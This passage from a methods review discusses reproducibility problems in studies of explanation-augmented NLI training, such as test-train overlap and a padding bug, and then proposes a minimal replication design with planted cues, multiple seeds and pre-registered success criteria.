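Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test prompts in Aegis 2.0 also appear in the training data, 34 of them with a different label. They removed all 219, along with 36 prompts whose text was redacted, which left 1,709. Someone who reproduced the study without this cleaning would be testing partly on training examples.

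Papers also omit details that their authors don't know about. InferSent, the network that Camburu and colleagues extended in 2018, represents a sentence by taking the largest value of each feature over all its words. Programs process sentences in batches and pad the shorter ones to equal length. If the padding is wrongly included when the program takes the maximum, a sentence's representation can depend on which other sentences are in its batch. Camburu and colleagues found and corrected a padding error in the InferSent code. A team that reused the original code would have inherited the error, while a team that rebuilt the baseline from InferSent's equations would have avoided it. Either team could have ended up with a different baseline from the one in the e-SNLI paper without knowing why.

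### Tests by other teams

No independent team appears to have published an attempt to rerun or rebuild the cue experiments by Ross and colleagues or Ludan and colleagues.

Researchers have rebuilt the experiments behind two related results. Three groups found that explanations barely change accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set. Rajani and colleagues reported a large gain from putting the explanation before the label, but two other groups that rebuilt the pipeline did not reproduce it.

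Zhu and colleagues tested their claim more widely than most. They repeated part of their study with three other models, with explanations written by two other models, and with new prompts written by two other people. In each case, explaining first still lowered accuracy on some tasks. They also searched learning rates across a thousandfold range on three datasets, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. The result is therefore unlikely to come from one model or setting, though an error in code shared by all the experiments could still have affected them.

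### A minimal replication

A small experiment on a current model could test both whether explanations help and whether they should come before or after the label. It should use an open-weight model with a few billion parameters, so that others can rerun the experiment later. Ideally, the model's training data would also be public, so that researchers could check whether it included SNLI or the test sets.

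The experiment needs three training sets. Two are random samples of e-SNLI, with 1,000 and 50,000 pairs, because Ross and colleagues found gains at the smaller size and losses at the larger one. The third has 1,000 pairs with a planted cue, consisting of 500 entailments whose first noun is plural and 500 other pairs whose first noun is not plural. This cue had a large effect on davinci, and its correlation with the label in an ordinary sample is only 0.007. Using this cue also avoids the arbitrary cluster numbers that complicate the embedding-cluster results.

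For each training set, the model would train on five kinds of target:

- the label alone
- the label, then the pair's own explanation
- the pair's own explanation, then the label
- the label, then an explanation from another pair with the same label
- an explanation from another pair with the same label, then the label

All five should have the same number of training steps and no extra label-only rows. Where there is an explanation, the average label loss and the average explanation loss should have equal weight. The reassigned explanations support the right label but do not fit the pair, as in Ludan and colleagues' control.

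The number of seeds should depend on how much the results vary. BART-Large's gain on the hard subset had a standard error of 0.91 points over five seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs. Ten seeds would then detect a true difference of 2 points about four times in five, and five seeds would detect it less than half the time. Five targets, three training sets and ten seeds make 150 runs. Trying three learning rates for each combination of target and training set, on a separate seed, adds 45. The total of 195 is well under a third of the number of runs Ross and colleagues needed.

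For the random samples, the researchers should mainly measure accuracy on CAD pairs with edited premises and on each half of HANS separately. For the planted cue, the test set should contain equal numbers of items on which the cue points to the right label and the wrong label. The researchers should report accuracy on each group and the correlation between predictions and the cue. They should run the label-only models first. If those models already get nearly every CAD and HANS item right, explanations have little cue reliance left to reduce, and the planted cue becomes the more useful test.

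To separate label choice from formatting problems, the researchers should compare the probabilities of the possible labels at the point where the model has to give one. In the explanation-first condition, the model would have to write its own explanation before that point. The researchers should also report how often the model produces a usable label when it writes the whole answer unaided.

Before training, the researchers should write down what would count as success. If explanations reduce cue reliance, accuracy should rise more on items where the cue fails than on items where it works, and real explanations should do better than reassigned ones. If this happens in both orders, training on explanations is enough for the benefit. If it happens only when the explanation comes first, the benefit probably depends on the text the model writes at test time. They should also release the code,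 seeds and every prediction, so that others can apply new measures of cue reliance without retraining the models.
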